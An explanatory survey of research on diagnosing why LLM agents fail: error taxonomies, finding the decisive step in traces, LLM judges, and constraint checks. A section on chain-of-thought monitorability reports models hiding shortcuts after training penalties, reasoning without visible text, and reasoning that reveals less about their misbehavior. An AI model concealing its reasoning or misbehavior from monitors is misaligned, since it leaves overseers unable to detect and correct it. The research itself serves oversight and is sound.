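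Many of these describe a particular bad inference. In temporal misordering, the agent blames an event that happened too late to be the cause, such as a database save at 12:20 for memory problems that began at 12:15. In confused provenance, a web service logs an error that occurred in another service, and the agent blames the web service. In simulation confusion, the agent assumes what a tool would have returned and later treats the assumption as an observation.

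GPT-5 then labeled 3,073 traces, giving each trace every label that applied. Its instructions gave a concrete test for each failure mode. For fabricated evidence, it had to search the alerts up to three times for the item the agent cited. For anchoring, it checked whether the agent had considered at least two plausible alternatives. GPT-5 also had to quote the sentence that justified each label. Two of the researchers reviewed only 30 of the labeled traces, about 1% of the total, and reported a kappa of 0.92.

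### Which failures went with wrong answers

For each failure mode, Riddell and colleagues compared how often the agent was right with and without the failure, and reported the difference between the two rates and their ratio. If, say, 34% of diagnoses were right without a certain failure and 18% were right with it, the difference would be 16 percentage points and the ratio 0.53, meaning that a correct diagnosis would be 47% less likely when the failure was present.

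Four modes had the clearest link with wrong answers:

- anchoring bias, where the agent settles on one explanation early
- repetition or stalled progress
- arbitrary evidence selection, where it follows up some alerts and neglects others that are earlier or more frequent
- failure to update belief, where it keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts.

Each was associated with a drop in accuracy of at least 15 points, whether the researchers scored the component, the fault type or both together. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely.

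A partly different set of reasoning errors was associated with paths that did not exist on the map of components. When an agent treated simulated results as real, speculated at length or repeated itself, the rate of valid paths was more than 29 points lower.

Runs with certain failures, including confused provenance and evidential insufficiency (using evidence too weak for the claim), tended to have better answers. This is probably because a run counted as correct if any of its three answers was right, but received the failure label if any was badly argued. Agents with a good first answer often seemed to add poorly supported second and third answers because the task required them.

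The link between these errors and correct answers also depended on the harness. Under ReAct, correct answers were about 1.5 times as likely with simulation confusion or excessive speculation as without it. In the plan-first harness, they were at least 78% less likely when either was present. Most of the affected plan-first runs had also crashed or hit a step limit (69% of those with simulation confusion and 81% of those with excessive speculation), which was much rarer under ReAct. Anyone using these labels for forecasting would therefore have to take the harness into account.

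Riddell and colleagues say these failures "predict" correctness, but the label and the answer come from the same run. A difficult fault could make an agent both repeat itself and answer wrongly, without the repetition causing the wrong answer. The judging instructions also refer to the correct answer. The judge, GPT-5, was told not to mark a failure merely because the agent disagreed with that answer, but knowing the outcome may still have made it more critical of the runs that went wrong. The study shows that detailed reasoning labels carry information about the run they describe, but it did not test whether an agent that anchors on one fault will anchor on the next.

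Failures specific to fault diagnosis were about equally common in all the models, while procedural failures varied widely with the model and the setup. This hints that the diagnostic labels might carry over better between models. An engineer might reasonably expect a new model of similar ability to misread metrics about as often as these models did, but would have to measure how often it gets stuck.

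### Deriving the categories automatically

Annotators who read failures from one domain tend to produce categories that suit that domain. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common set of categories from many benchmarks. Their work covers language models in general, and most of the benchmarks require a direct answer, although one tests tool calls.

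The ErrorMap method first analyzes wrong answers one at a time. A language model lists what a correct solution would need, such as certain facts or calculation steps, and checks the wrong answer against each item. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short free-form label. In the second stage, a language model goes through these labels in batches, proposes categories, revises them as new labels arrive, and then assigns each error to a category. It can split categories into subcategories in the same way.

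Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the method to results from 83 models on 35 datasets, covering medicine, tables, code and other areas. They sampled about 10% of the failures, or roughly 7,000. The resulting taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, has 17 top-level categories. The most common is "logical reasoning error", followed by "missing required element", "computation error", "incorrect identification" and "specification misinterpretation".

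The method allows comparisons across fields because a medical answer and a piece of code receive labels from the same list. It also showed that models often leave out something the question required, even when the rest of the answer is right. The researchers consider this failure neglected.

But the top-level categories are too coarse to identify a specific inference. "Logical reasoning error" covers any failure "in logical inference, deduction, or applying correct reasoning steps". "Missing required element" describes a flaw in the finished answer, which could have many causes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also give the analyzing model correct answers from other models, and note that these help it compare outputs rather than diagnose root causes.

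They observe that the categories did not overlap, and suggest that this means the method is not very sensitive to sample size. The lack of overlap is weak evidence, because the model is instructed in the last step to remove ambiguity from the list. Some similar categories still look hard to separate, since a wrong total could be a computation error or a counting error.

### Which categories name a reasoning error?

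The three parts of a reasoning error (the evidence, the conclusion and why the conclusion does not follow) can also be used to test categories. The test is whether a category describes what kind of evidence and conclusion an annotator should look for and how the two conflict, since no category can contain the facts of a particular run. The table applies this test to some of the categories, and a few of the verdicts are debatable.

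| Category | Evidence | Conclusion or decision | Why it does not follow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (*AgentDebug*) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Fails |
| Tool output misinterpretation (Deshpande and colleagues) | A tool's output | A reading of it | The output means something else | Passes |
| Formatting error (Deshpande and colleagues) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Fails |
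| Misinterpretation of tool output (Barke and colleagues) | A tool's output | A stated or implied reading | It contradicts the output or omits a crucial part | Passes |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure (Barke and colleagues) | An instruction or plan | To depart from it | Not given | Passes in part |
| Temporal misordering (Riddell and colleagues) | Times of events | One event caused another | The supposed cause came later | Passes |
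| Failure to update belief (Riddell and colleagues) | A later result | An earlier claim still holds | The result contradicts it | Passes |
| Repetition or failure to resume (Riddell and colleagues) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Fails |
| Logical reasoning error (Ashury-Tahan and colleagues) | Not given | Not given | Some inference is faulty | Fails |

Of the four failure modes that Riddell and colleagues linked most clearly with wrong answers, failure to update belief is plainly a reasoning error. Arbitrary evidence selection is one too, if the choice of what to investigate counts as a decision. Repetition is not a reasoning error, and anchoring is doubtful because it describes how widely the agent searched. An agent that anchors on the right answer may have a well-supported conclusion. A label can therefore have a strong link with failure without naming a reasoning error, so the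 search for useful predictors should not exclude visible patterns such as repetition.

### Matching the categories across schemes

The schemes use different words for similar errors. The next table lists the closest equivalents, judged from the definitions, but few match exactly. For example, "metric interpretation error" covers only one kind of misread data.

| Error | Barke and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues | Riddell and colleagues | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues |
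|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads information it received | Misinterpretation of tool output | Tool output misinterpretation | Metric interpretation error | No match |
| Makes up information | Invention of new information | Hallucination | Fabricated evidence | Factual error |
| Misunderstands the task | Intent–plan misalignment | Incorrect problem identification | No match | Specification misinterpretation |
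| Ignores an instruction | Instruction or plan adherence failure | Instruction non-compliance | No match | Missing required element |
| Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | No match | No match | Failure to update belief | No match |
| Settles on one explanation too early | No match | No match | Anchoring bias | No match |
| Repeats steps without progress | No match | Resource abuse | Repetition or failure to resume | No match |

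The five groups in *AgentDebug* are too broad for a row-by-row comparison.

Made-up information is the only error with a counterpart in all four schemes. The gaps between the schemes are partly due to the tasks. Every run in the cloud study had the same instructions, so misunderstanding the user was hardly an issue. ErrorAtlas comes mainly from single answers, where a model has little chance to receive new evidence and ignore it.

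The labeling rules create other gaps. If an agent in Barke and colleagues' data kept a belief after a tool had contradicted it, the annotators would probably call this a misinterpretation of the tool's output, which would erase the distinction between misreading a result and failing to revise a belief. The two may need different tests. A researcher could provoke a misreading by making a result easy to misunderstand, but testing for a failure to revise would require letting the agent form a belief first and then showing it a clear result against it.

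### Labels from human psychology

"Anchoring bias" comes from psychology, where it usually means that people's estimates stay too close to a starting value. Other papers on agents borrow from psychology more freely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists "cognitive errors" that investigators might look for, including failure to allocate attention, inadequate memory capacity and distraction from a goal. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) compares agents' mistakes about cause and effect with those of humans, and attributes some failures to a lack of "introspection capacity".

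Such labels may describe behavior without identifying its cause. For example, an annotator might write "confirmation bias" because an agent searched only for evidence that supported its first idea. Decades of research cover when this bias appears in people and what reduces it, but those findings may not apply to a language model. The agent may have searched narrowly because the harness allowed few tool calls, because one noisy alert filled most of its context, or because its training rewarded short investigations. Each of these causes needs a different fix, and people who take "confirmation bias" as an explanation may not look for the actual cause.

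Riddell and colleagues' judge applies the anchoring label when an agent had the opportunity to explore but considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives. This rule is clear, but it measures how widely the agent searched, not whether an early idea distorted how it weighed later evidence.

A label can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism, provided that it has a clear rule and leads to predictions that could fail. In an example from Huang and colleagues, one agent analyzes data but does not export the results as a spreadsheet, and another queries a database but does not export the results in a different format. Both may have made the same error of completing the computation without delivering its output. Their system, ProbeAgent, turns plain-language explanations like this one into new tests. If the agent also fails to deliver its output in those tests, the label has some predictive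 value, whatever the cause inside the model.

This reply works for prediction but not for repair, where the cause matters more. Changing the agent's inputs can help find the cause. In the cloud study, Riddell and colleagues withheld one kind of alert at a time. Removing the numerous, noisy alerts about calls between services usually raised the rate of valid paths, by as much as 28 points. They had noticed that models often concentrated on these calls and ignored other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. The fixation therefore seems to have come at least partly from the input. An annotator who had written only "anchoring bias" might have tried to make the agent more open-minded, when removing some of the alerts would have helped.

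The psychological term adds little to a plain description. "Considered only one cause" describes the same behavior as "anchoring bias", and annotators can apply it with the same rule. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also includes plain descriptions, such as drawing conclusions from insufficient information, which would fit the sales run without any claim about the agent's attention or memory.

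## Finding the step where the failure began

The root-cause label on a failed run depends on which step the annotator labels. In the sales run, the label would be a wrong choice of table at step 2, a misread tool result at step 4, and a skipped check at step 6. The choice of step also affected the label for the Magentic-One run in which the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded. The automated judge that Barke and colleagues built picked step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent after the run had already gone wrong, and labeled the run as a triggered guardrail instead of invented information.

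### Four definitions of the step

Researchers have used at least four definitions. The table applies each of them to the sales run.

| Target | Rule | Step in the sales run | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake | The earliest wrong step | 2, or 4 under a narrower rule | Reading the trace up to that step |
| First unrecovered error | The earliest failure from which the agent does not recover | 4 | Reading the whole trace |
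| Decisive error | The earliest error whose correction would have let the run succeed | Probably 4 | Rerunning the task with the step corrected |
| Point of no return | The earliest step after which every continuation fails | 8, or 6 under a rule about verifiers | Rerunning the task from many points |

Rahman and colleagues label a step as the first mistake only if the agent commits to a thought or action rather than just reading something, the step is wrong on the evidence available, and it leads the task away from a solution. In step 2 of the sales run, the agent only read data, and it could still have reached the right table with one more query. Annotators using this rule would probably skip step 2 and mark step 4.

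Barke and colleagues look for the first error from which the agent never recovered. Their annotators began by marking every failure in a trace, including those the agent later fixed. These initial lists contained 295 failures across 44 Magentic-One traces.

Barke and colleagues also call the chosen step "unrecoverable", but a trace can show only that an agent did not recover, not that it couldn't have. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs in a computer terminal and marked the step at which each became "empirically unrecoverable", by which they mean only that they saw no later recovery. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, had reached the unrecoverable stage by about step 12, and showed a visible sign of failure by about step 16.

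The definition of a decisive error comes from Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a dataset called Who&When. They write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several errors qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. Which error that is depends on what happens after the correction. They write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means the agent makes no more mistakes, then correcting step 2 of the sales run would also lead to success, because a perfect agent would notice the missing rows at step 4. The decisive error would then usually be the first mistake.

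Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) word the definition differently in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They correct one step and let the run continue from there. Correcting step 2 this way sends the sales agent straight to the "orders" table, where it gets the same 1,000 rows and probably misreads them again. Step 4 is then the decisive step rather than step 2.

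Even this version is incomplete, because agents can behave differently each time they run. If researchers correct step 2 and rerun the agent ten times, it might notice the missing rows in two of those reruns. The formula treats each corrected run as a success or a failure, so researchers would still have to decide how often the reruns must succeed.

Chen and colleagues define the point of no return as

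t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T≤t) }.

Here T≤t is the run up to step t, C(T≤t) is the set of all continuations the system could produce from there, and ⊕ joins a continuation to the run so far. Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formula gives the first step from which no continuation succeeds.

In the sales run, the agent could still have made the finance comparison at step 6. Even after writing the report at step 7, it could have gone back to the data. So the formula, taken literally, gives step 8, where the run ends. It would give the last step of most runs, unless the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

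Under Chen and colleagues' rule about verifiers, the failure's starting point moves back to step 6 if part of the system was responsible for making the comparison.

### Why reading the trace is not enough

A trace contains only one continuation from each step. That is enough to judge whether a step was wrong or whether the agent later fixed the problem. But identifying the decisive error or the point of no return requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the only way to find out is to rerun it. If a rerun from a step succeeds, that step was not the point of no return, but no number of failed reruns can prove that every continuation from it would fail.

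Most published labels nevertheless come from reading the logs. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, another set of real-world questions. Magentic-One produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 come from teams that the CaptainAgent algorithm assembled for individual questions. Three experts divided up the logs and named one responsible agent and one step for each. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labeling took about 84 hours in total. The labels are therefore expert estimates of what correcting a step would have done.

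Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, comes with software for replaying its 220 failed runs, but their annotators also worked by reading. An automated method uses the replays to test up to three steps that it finds suspicious. At each one, it changes the agent's input to steer the agent away from the suspected error, then examines the next three steps. It does not continue to the end of the task, because Chen and colleagues found that many failures come from the design of the system, so even a good correction may not make a long run succeed. Replaying can therefore show that a step was wrong in its immediate context, but not that it caused the run to fail. It raised the method's accuracy in finding the labeled step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

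In *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), two annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each of 102 failed coding runs. For 30 of these runs, chosen at random, they wrote a corrected version of the marked step without consulting the reference solution. They kept everything before that step unchanged and let the agent finish the run. All 30 runs succeeded.

This is much better evidence than a reading of the trace, because it shows that fixing the marked step was enough to make the run succeed. But it doesn't show that the step was the earliest one where a fix would have worked. Correcting step 6 of the sales run would probably make it succeed too, although the decisive error came at step 4. To test whether a label marks the earliest error, researchers would also have to correct each suspicious step before it and confirm that those runs still fail.

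Some of the 30 runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without help. A comparison group, in which the agent resumes from the same point without a correction, would show how many. A correction written by a person may contain an insight the agent lacked, since finding the cause of a bug can be most of the work of fixing it. Wang, Xie and Huo note that the result does not prove that the marked step was the only cause.

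The researchers also limited the check to runs that failed exactly one test, because failures on several tests might have several causes. This left 102 of the 364 runs that remained after they removed unclear tasks and unfair tests. The check therefore covers the failures most likely to have a single cause and leaves out about 70% of the usable runs.

### When a second reader labels the same runs

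In one Magentic-One run, Who&When places the start of the failure at step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not get the documents it needed, while Barke and colleagues place it at step 33. Between those steps, the coordinating agent handed the job to an agent that works with files. That agent downloaded a PDF and later tried to read it from a location that did not exist.

Barke and colleagues use the case to argue that Who&When missed the recovery. But if the browsing agent had obtained the documents at step 3, the problem at step 33 might never have arisen, so step 3 could be the correct answer under Who&When's own definition. The choice matters for a taxonomy of reasoning errors because the agent at step 3 may have faced an access problem, while the agent at step 33 acted on a false belief about where the file was.

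*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison, in which Claude read 88 Who&When runs and marked the step where the error that led to the failure first entered. Claude chose the same step as the human annotators in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier step was usually one where a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, which the agent then acted on at the step the humans had marked. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step, the agents had repaired the error the humans had marked and then failed for another reason.

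The researchers checked the 11 later cases by hand but have not measured how well Claude's labels match those of human annotators using the same instructions. If the 37 earlier origins are right, a taxonomy built on the Who&When steps would sometimes record a bad action and miss the belief behind it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also found a problem that can be identified without judging the agents' reasoning. A text search showed that a content filter run by the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When lists an agent other than the coordinator as the cause of failure in 21 of those 25 runs. These labels may still be right, because an earlier mistake could have kept the run going long enough to trigger the filter. But anyone who counts causes from the labels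 will miss the filter's involvement.

### Original and inherited mistakes

Rahman and colleagues analyzed 2,518 traces: 1,851 from terminal tasks, 565 from software repair and 102 from bioinformatics. They later selected 1,423 of these for TRAVERSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first mistake. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every trace, and a third settled disagreements. Every step in the terminal and software traces also had a label of correct or incorrect.

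They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify 6,967 mistakes from those two kinds of task. The model chose from 88 categories that the researchers had drawn up beforehand, but it did not decide which steps were wrong. Of the 88 categories, 78 occurred. A second model often chose a different category but agreed with the first much better on the family, so the researchers draw conclusions only about families.

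The model also marked each mistake as inherited if it followed from an earlier mistake in the same run, and as original otherwise (the paper's terms are "cascade" and "root"). For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed and then issues three commands that fail for that reason, the assumption is the original mistake and the three commands are inherited ones.

The table gives the results for each family. The last column is the number of mistakes multiplied by the original share, rounded to the nearest ten.

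| Family | Mistakes | Share of all mistakes | Original share | Original mistakes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3,144 | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning and strategy | 1,674 | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning and inference | 749 | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tool and environment | 479 | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Metacognition (judging its own progress) | 297 | 4.3% | 19% | 60 |
| Termination | 189 | 2.7% | 62% | 120 |
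| Verification and testing | 182 | 2.6% | 43% | 80 |
| Perception | 102 | 1.5% | 51% | 50 |
| Memory and context | 86 | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |
| Output and formatting | 65 | 0.9% | 68% | 40 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning mistakes start failures, and that faulty actions are mostly symptoms. The data partly support this conclusion, since about 65% of action mistakes are inherited, compared with 31% of reasoning mistakes.

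But a family with a high original share can still produce few original mistakes. Tool and environment mistakes have the highest original share, at 75%, but the original ones make up only about 5% of all mistakes. Original action mistakes make up about 16% of all mistakes (45.1% × 35%), compared with 11% for planning and 7% for reasoning, so planning and reasoning together produce only slightly more original mistakes than action does. Eliminating every reasoning mistake would leave about five-sixths of the original mistakes in place, apart from any that later reasoning mistakes had helped to cause.

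The figures for first mistakes fit the claim better, although reasoning or planning still accounted for less than half of those mistakes. Of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, 46% went wrong first in reasoning or planning and 24% in action.

The 46% is not the share of reasoning errors as defined here. The planning family includes doing work beyond the task, which may involve no bad inference. The most common category overall is a flawed strategy, an approach that cannot solve the task. Choosing such a strategy is a reasoning error only if the agent already had evidence against it.

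Other reasoning errors are probably classified under different families. The sales agent's misreading at step 4 would count as a perception mistake, because that family includes misread observations and partly read outputs. Wrong assumptions about which software is available belong to the tool and environment family. The figures for the reasoning family could therefore understate how often agents draw conclusions their evidence does not support.

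The definitions also explain some of the difference between action and reasoning. One action category covers agents that repeat a failed command without changing it. A judge will nearly always find an earlier mistake behind such a step, whatever caused that mistake. The judging model recorded which earlier step led to each inherited mistake, so researchers could run a more direct test by counting how many inherited action mistakes go back to a reasoning mistake and how many to another action.

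Mistakes tend to come in runs. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The original share also fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. These patterns are consistent with mistakes spreading, but differences between tasks could produce some of the clustering. An agent on a very hard task may make many mistakes in a row without one causing the next.

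Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about causes. They classified what triggered the decisive error in each of their 1,184 failed runs, and report that failures are "predominantly driven by epistemic errors", which concern what the agent knows or believes. Claude drafted these labels, but two people reviewed every trace and made the final decisions. The two studies are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on the same terminal benchmark and they have five models in common. Their agreement supports the conclusion for terminal tasks, but provides little evidence about other tasks, such as customer service.

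How much the first mistake matters depends on the task, and in software repair it often does not decide the outcome. Agents recovered from it in 76% of software repair runs, whether or not they had noticed it. In terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of the runs where they did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to feedback, because a failing software test exposes an error and a passing one confirms the fix.

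### Failed runs with no single cause

In Rahman and colleagues' data, 588 failed runs (43%) had no single turning point. The proportion was 50% in software repair, 43% in terminal tasks and 28% in bioinformatics. The study's totals imply that annotators marked every step in these runs as correct.

Rahman and colleagues' explanation, that problems built up gradually, is plausible, but other explanations would leave the same record. Annotators may have missed a mistake, or the benchmark may have rejected a correct solution. Some agents may have made reasonable choices throughout and still run out of time. Whatever the explanation, the percentages for first mistakes cover only the other 57% of failures.

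Other runs fail for more than one reason. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of 95 runs, including 8 in which the second fault was in the harness. Such runs may have no decisive error. Suppose the sales agent had also converted some of the amounts from the wrong currency. If the row count were corrected but the agent repeated the currency error in the rerun, the total would still be wrong. The same would be true if the currency were corrected but the agent repeated the row-count error, so neither error would be decisive. An annotator who had to choose one step would have to choose arbitrarily.

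Most flawed runs contain more than one mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' software and terminal data, runs with at least one mistake had about six on average, and about three of those were original. An annotator who records only one cause discards the others, including any that might recur in a different task. Barke and colleagues avoid part of this loss by listing all the failures as well as the one they select as the root cause.

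### How well language models find the step

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers would like language models to do it. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the decisive step in only 14.2% of Who&When runs. Later methods have improved on this. Liao and colleagues beat the previous best result by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One runs, or only two of the 58 runs, and by 4.40 points on the CaptainAgent runs.

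Rahman and colleagues tested six models on TRAVERSE. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the exact first mistake in software repair, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 was best in terminal tasks, at 32.3%. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% on the bioinformatics runs, which are much shorter. A small model that the researchers trained to find the first mistake did better, and newer models may too.

The models often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7% of software runs and 53.5% of terminal runs. This would help a developer who is about to read that part of the trace anyway, but it is not accurate enough for classification. In the sales run, steps 2 and 6 are each two steps from step 4, but an annotator would give all three steps different labels.

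Giving the judge more evidence can help. Barke and colleagues' judge can consult a list of rule violations, and their system draws the rules from tool descriptions and company policies. With GPT-5 as the judge, this raised accuracy in finding the first unrecovered error from 29.9% to 42.7% in retail tasks. For Magentic-One, the best version reached 36.4%, compared with 32.6% without the extra evidence. Accuracy for cloud incidents was above 80% even without the list, but half of those traces have three steps or fewer.

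Errors by the judge may also distort the overall counts. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, the judge found the labeled step in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. A judge that tends to choose late steps will pick more inherited mistakes, which are more common near the end of a run. A developer who relied on its labels could conclude that the agent's main problem was failed commands, when many of those failures came from earlier false beliefs.

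## Inferring the reasoning error from an incomplete record

A trace records the model's text and actions but not the computation that produced them, so it is harder to establish what an agent wrongly concluded than which tool it used. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Evidence to Action* about agents that issue refunds or change records. The trace shows what information the agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on.

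### Stated, implied and guessed errors

Sometimes the agent states its mistaken belief outright. At step 4 of the sales run, it wrote that it had every order. An annotator can quote that line and the row count that contradicts it.

Suppose the log leaves out the agent's written reasoning. The annotator sees the same tool result, followed by a sum over 1,000 rows and a report that gives this sum as the quarter's total. The error is now implied. The report contradicts the evidence whatever the agent believed, but several beliefs could explain it. The agent may have overlooked the row count, assumed that the other 3,212 rows were duplicates, or noticed that they were missing and decided not to fetch them. These possibilities lead to different predictions about what would prevent the error. Displaying the row count more prominently might help an agent that overlooked it, but not one that saw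 it and carried on.

An annotator who also writes that the agent was overconfident or in a hurry to finish is guessing, because nothing in the trace supports either claim.

An implied error can occur even when the action turns out to be right. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent looks up one charge and then refunds a different charge of the same amount. The refund may be permitted and go through, but the agent never established that the charge it refunded was the duplicate. An annotator can see this from the two charge numbers alone.

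### How often written reasoning reflects what drove an answer

Even a stated error is only evidence about what happened inside the model. Researchers call written reasoning, or "chain of thought", faithful if it reflects what drove the output. A common test adds a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to a multiple-choice question. If the model picks the answer in the hint, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

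In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) analyzed 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a hint to the wrong answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 33%. In 11.8% of cases, neither did. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint varied widely between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, found improvement within model families but concluded that training had not yet removed the problem.

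The 88% figure probably overstates faithfulness. Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "expert", which can appear in a model's output even when it doesn't acknowledge the hint's influence. Some models may also have picked the wrong answer for other reasons. But a keyword search also misses paraphrases.

Other methods give different results. Young reports that Anthropic researchers found faithfulness as low as 25% for some types of hint in a similar 2025 test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The choice of classifier alone can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

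These rates don't carry over directly to agents' mistakes. Some hints involved leaked answers, and training may have taught models not to mention these in their replies. An agent has no similar reason to leave out a row count. But comparing 1,000 with 4,212 is easy enough that a model may not write anything about it.

Finding out whether reasoning caused an action requires an experiment. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives an example from driving. If researchers change the model's written plan from keeping its lane to turning right, the vehicle should turn right. If it stays in its lane, something other than the written plan was controlling it. A similar experiment on the sales run would change step 4 to "I have 1,000 of 4,212 orders" and check whether the agent fetches the rest. Even if it did, this would show only that the agent can act on a correct statement,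 not why it wrote the wrong one.

Researchers can also look inside a model if they have access to its weights. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes tests on an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a simple grid world with a key and a door. Small classifiers predicted from the model's internal activations whether it had the key and whether the door was open. On new states, they were right every time before the model reasoned and almost 90% of the time afterward. Estimates of the agent's preferences, however, correctly predicted its next action at most 45.2% of the time. Motives may therefore be hard to infer even with full access to a model in a very simple setting.

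### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to an observer: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

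In OpenAI's tests from March 2026, models struggled to control their written reasoning, and their control declined with more training after the initial phase. The November results on control are less reassuring and suggest that developers can't assume this pattern will continue, at least for every kind of training. Training can also remove evidence from the text directly. For example, a penalty on written reasoning at Google led a model to mention its shortcuts less often, according to a safety document quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

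An agent could misread a result and act on the misreading without writing anything about it, so a record with no stated error gives an annotator weak evidence that the agent reasoned well.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to it outperformed monitors given only actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more. But this advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. These studies mostly concern misbehavior, and honest mistakes may leave clearer traces.

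### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Customers of commercial models often can't see the full reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs return only a summary, typically written by a cheaper model and much shorter than the original. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral whose raw reasoning is available. It also lists Claude Opus 4 as providing raw reasoning through Anthropic's API, so access may depend on the model and the date. An annotator can still look for errors in a summary, but in less detail.

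The missing text probably matters most when an agent misreads a tool result. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning and visible actions into eight types of work, including retrieving, interpreting and verifying information. At higher reasoning settings, agents could devote more of their reasoning to interpreting and checking results. In the sales run, step 4 might then disappear from the visible record, which would go straight from the query to the sum.

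Hiding the reasoning can therefore change the label as well as how confident an annotator should be in it. The full text shows that the sales run is a misreading at step 4, but an annotator without it may notice only the skipped comparison with the finance summary and label the run a verification error. If many runs change labels this way, a commercial agent will seem to misread fewer results than an open-weight agent that makes the same errors. Researchers could measure the effect by having annotators label the same open-weight traces twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

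### Checking actions against constraints

AgentRx, the diagnostic system that Barke and colleagues built, relies less on agents' accounts of their own thinking. It compares what an agent does with constraints, which are conditions that should hold at a given step. The process has five stages:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of the tools, along with the company's policy if there is one, and writes constraints for the whole run. In retail, for example, the agent must describe a cancellation and get the customer's explicit consent before carrying it out.
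2. At each step, the model adds constraints based on the task and on what the tools have returned so far.
3. The system tests every constraint that applies to the step. Ordinary code checks counts, identifiers and formats, while a language model checks matters such as whether the customer agreed.
4. The system logs each violation with the step number and the evidence.
5. A judge, also a language model, reads the trace and the log. It picks the first step where a violation is enough to explain the failure, and chooses a category. It can disregard violations that seem irrelevant.

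In the paper's notation, each constraint C has a guard G, which equals 1 when the constraint applies, and an assertion Φ, which is either satisfied or violated. With k for the step and e for the evidence, the log is

V = { (k, C, e) : G = 1 and Φ = violated at step k }.

The guard prevents irrelevant alarms. A constraint about cancellations, for instance, does nothing at a step where the agent only looks up a product.

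In one retail run, for example, an agent looked up a T-shirt and told the customer that 11 options were available. The tool had returned a list of variants, each flagged as in stock or not. AgentRx generated a short program to check the agent's statement. The program takes the number before "available" in the agent's message, counts the in-stock variants in the latest product lookup, and compares the two. The numbers differed, so AgentRx logged a violation. Human annotators also marked the count as a misinterpretation of the tool's output.

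The check doesn't require the agent's private reasoning, because the agent stated the wrong number to the customer. The check proves that the number was wrong, but not why. The agent may have included out-of-stock variants, lost count, or never counted.

The program can also raise a false alarm. If no number comes directly before "available", it uses the first number in the message. Suppose 10 of 12 shirts are in stock, and the agent correctly replies that there are 12 shirts and 10 are available. The program would take the 12, compare it with 10 and report a violation.

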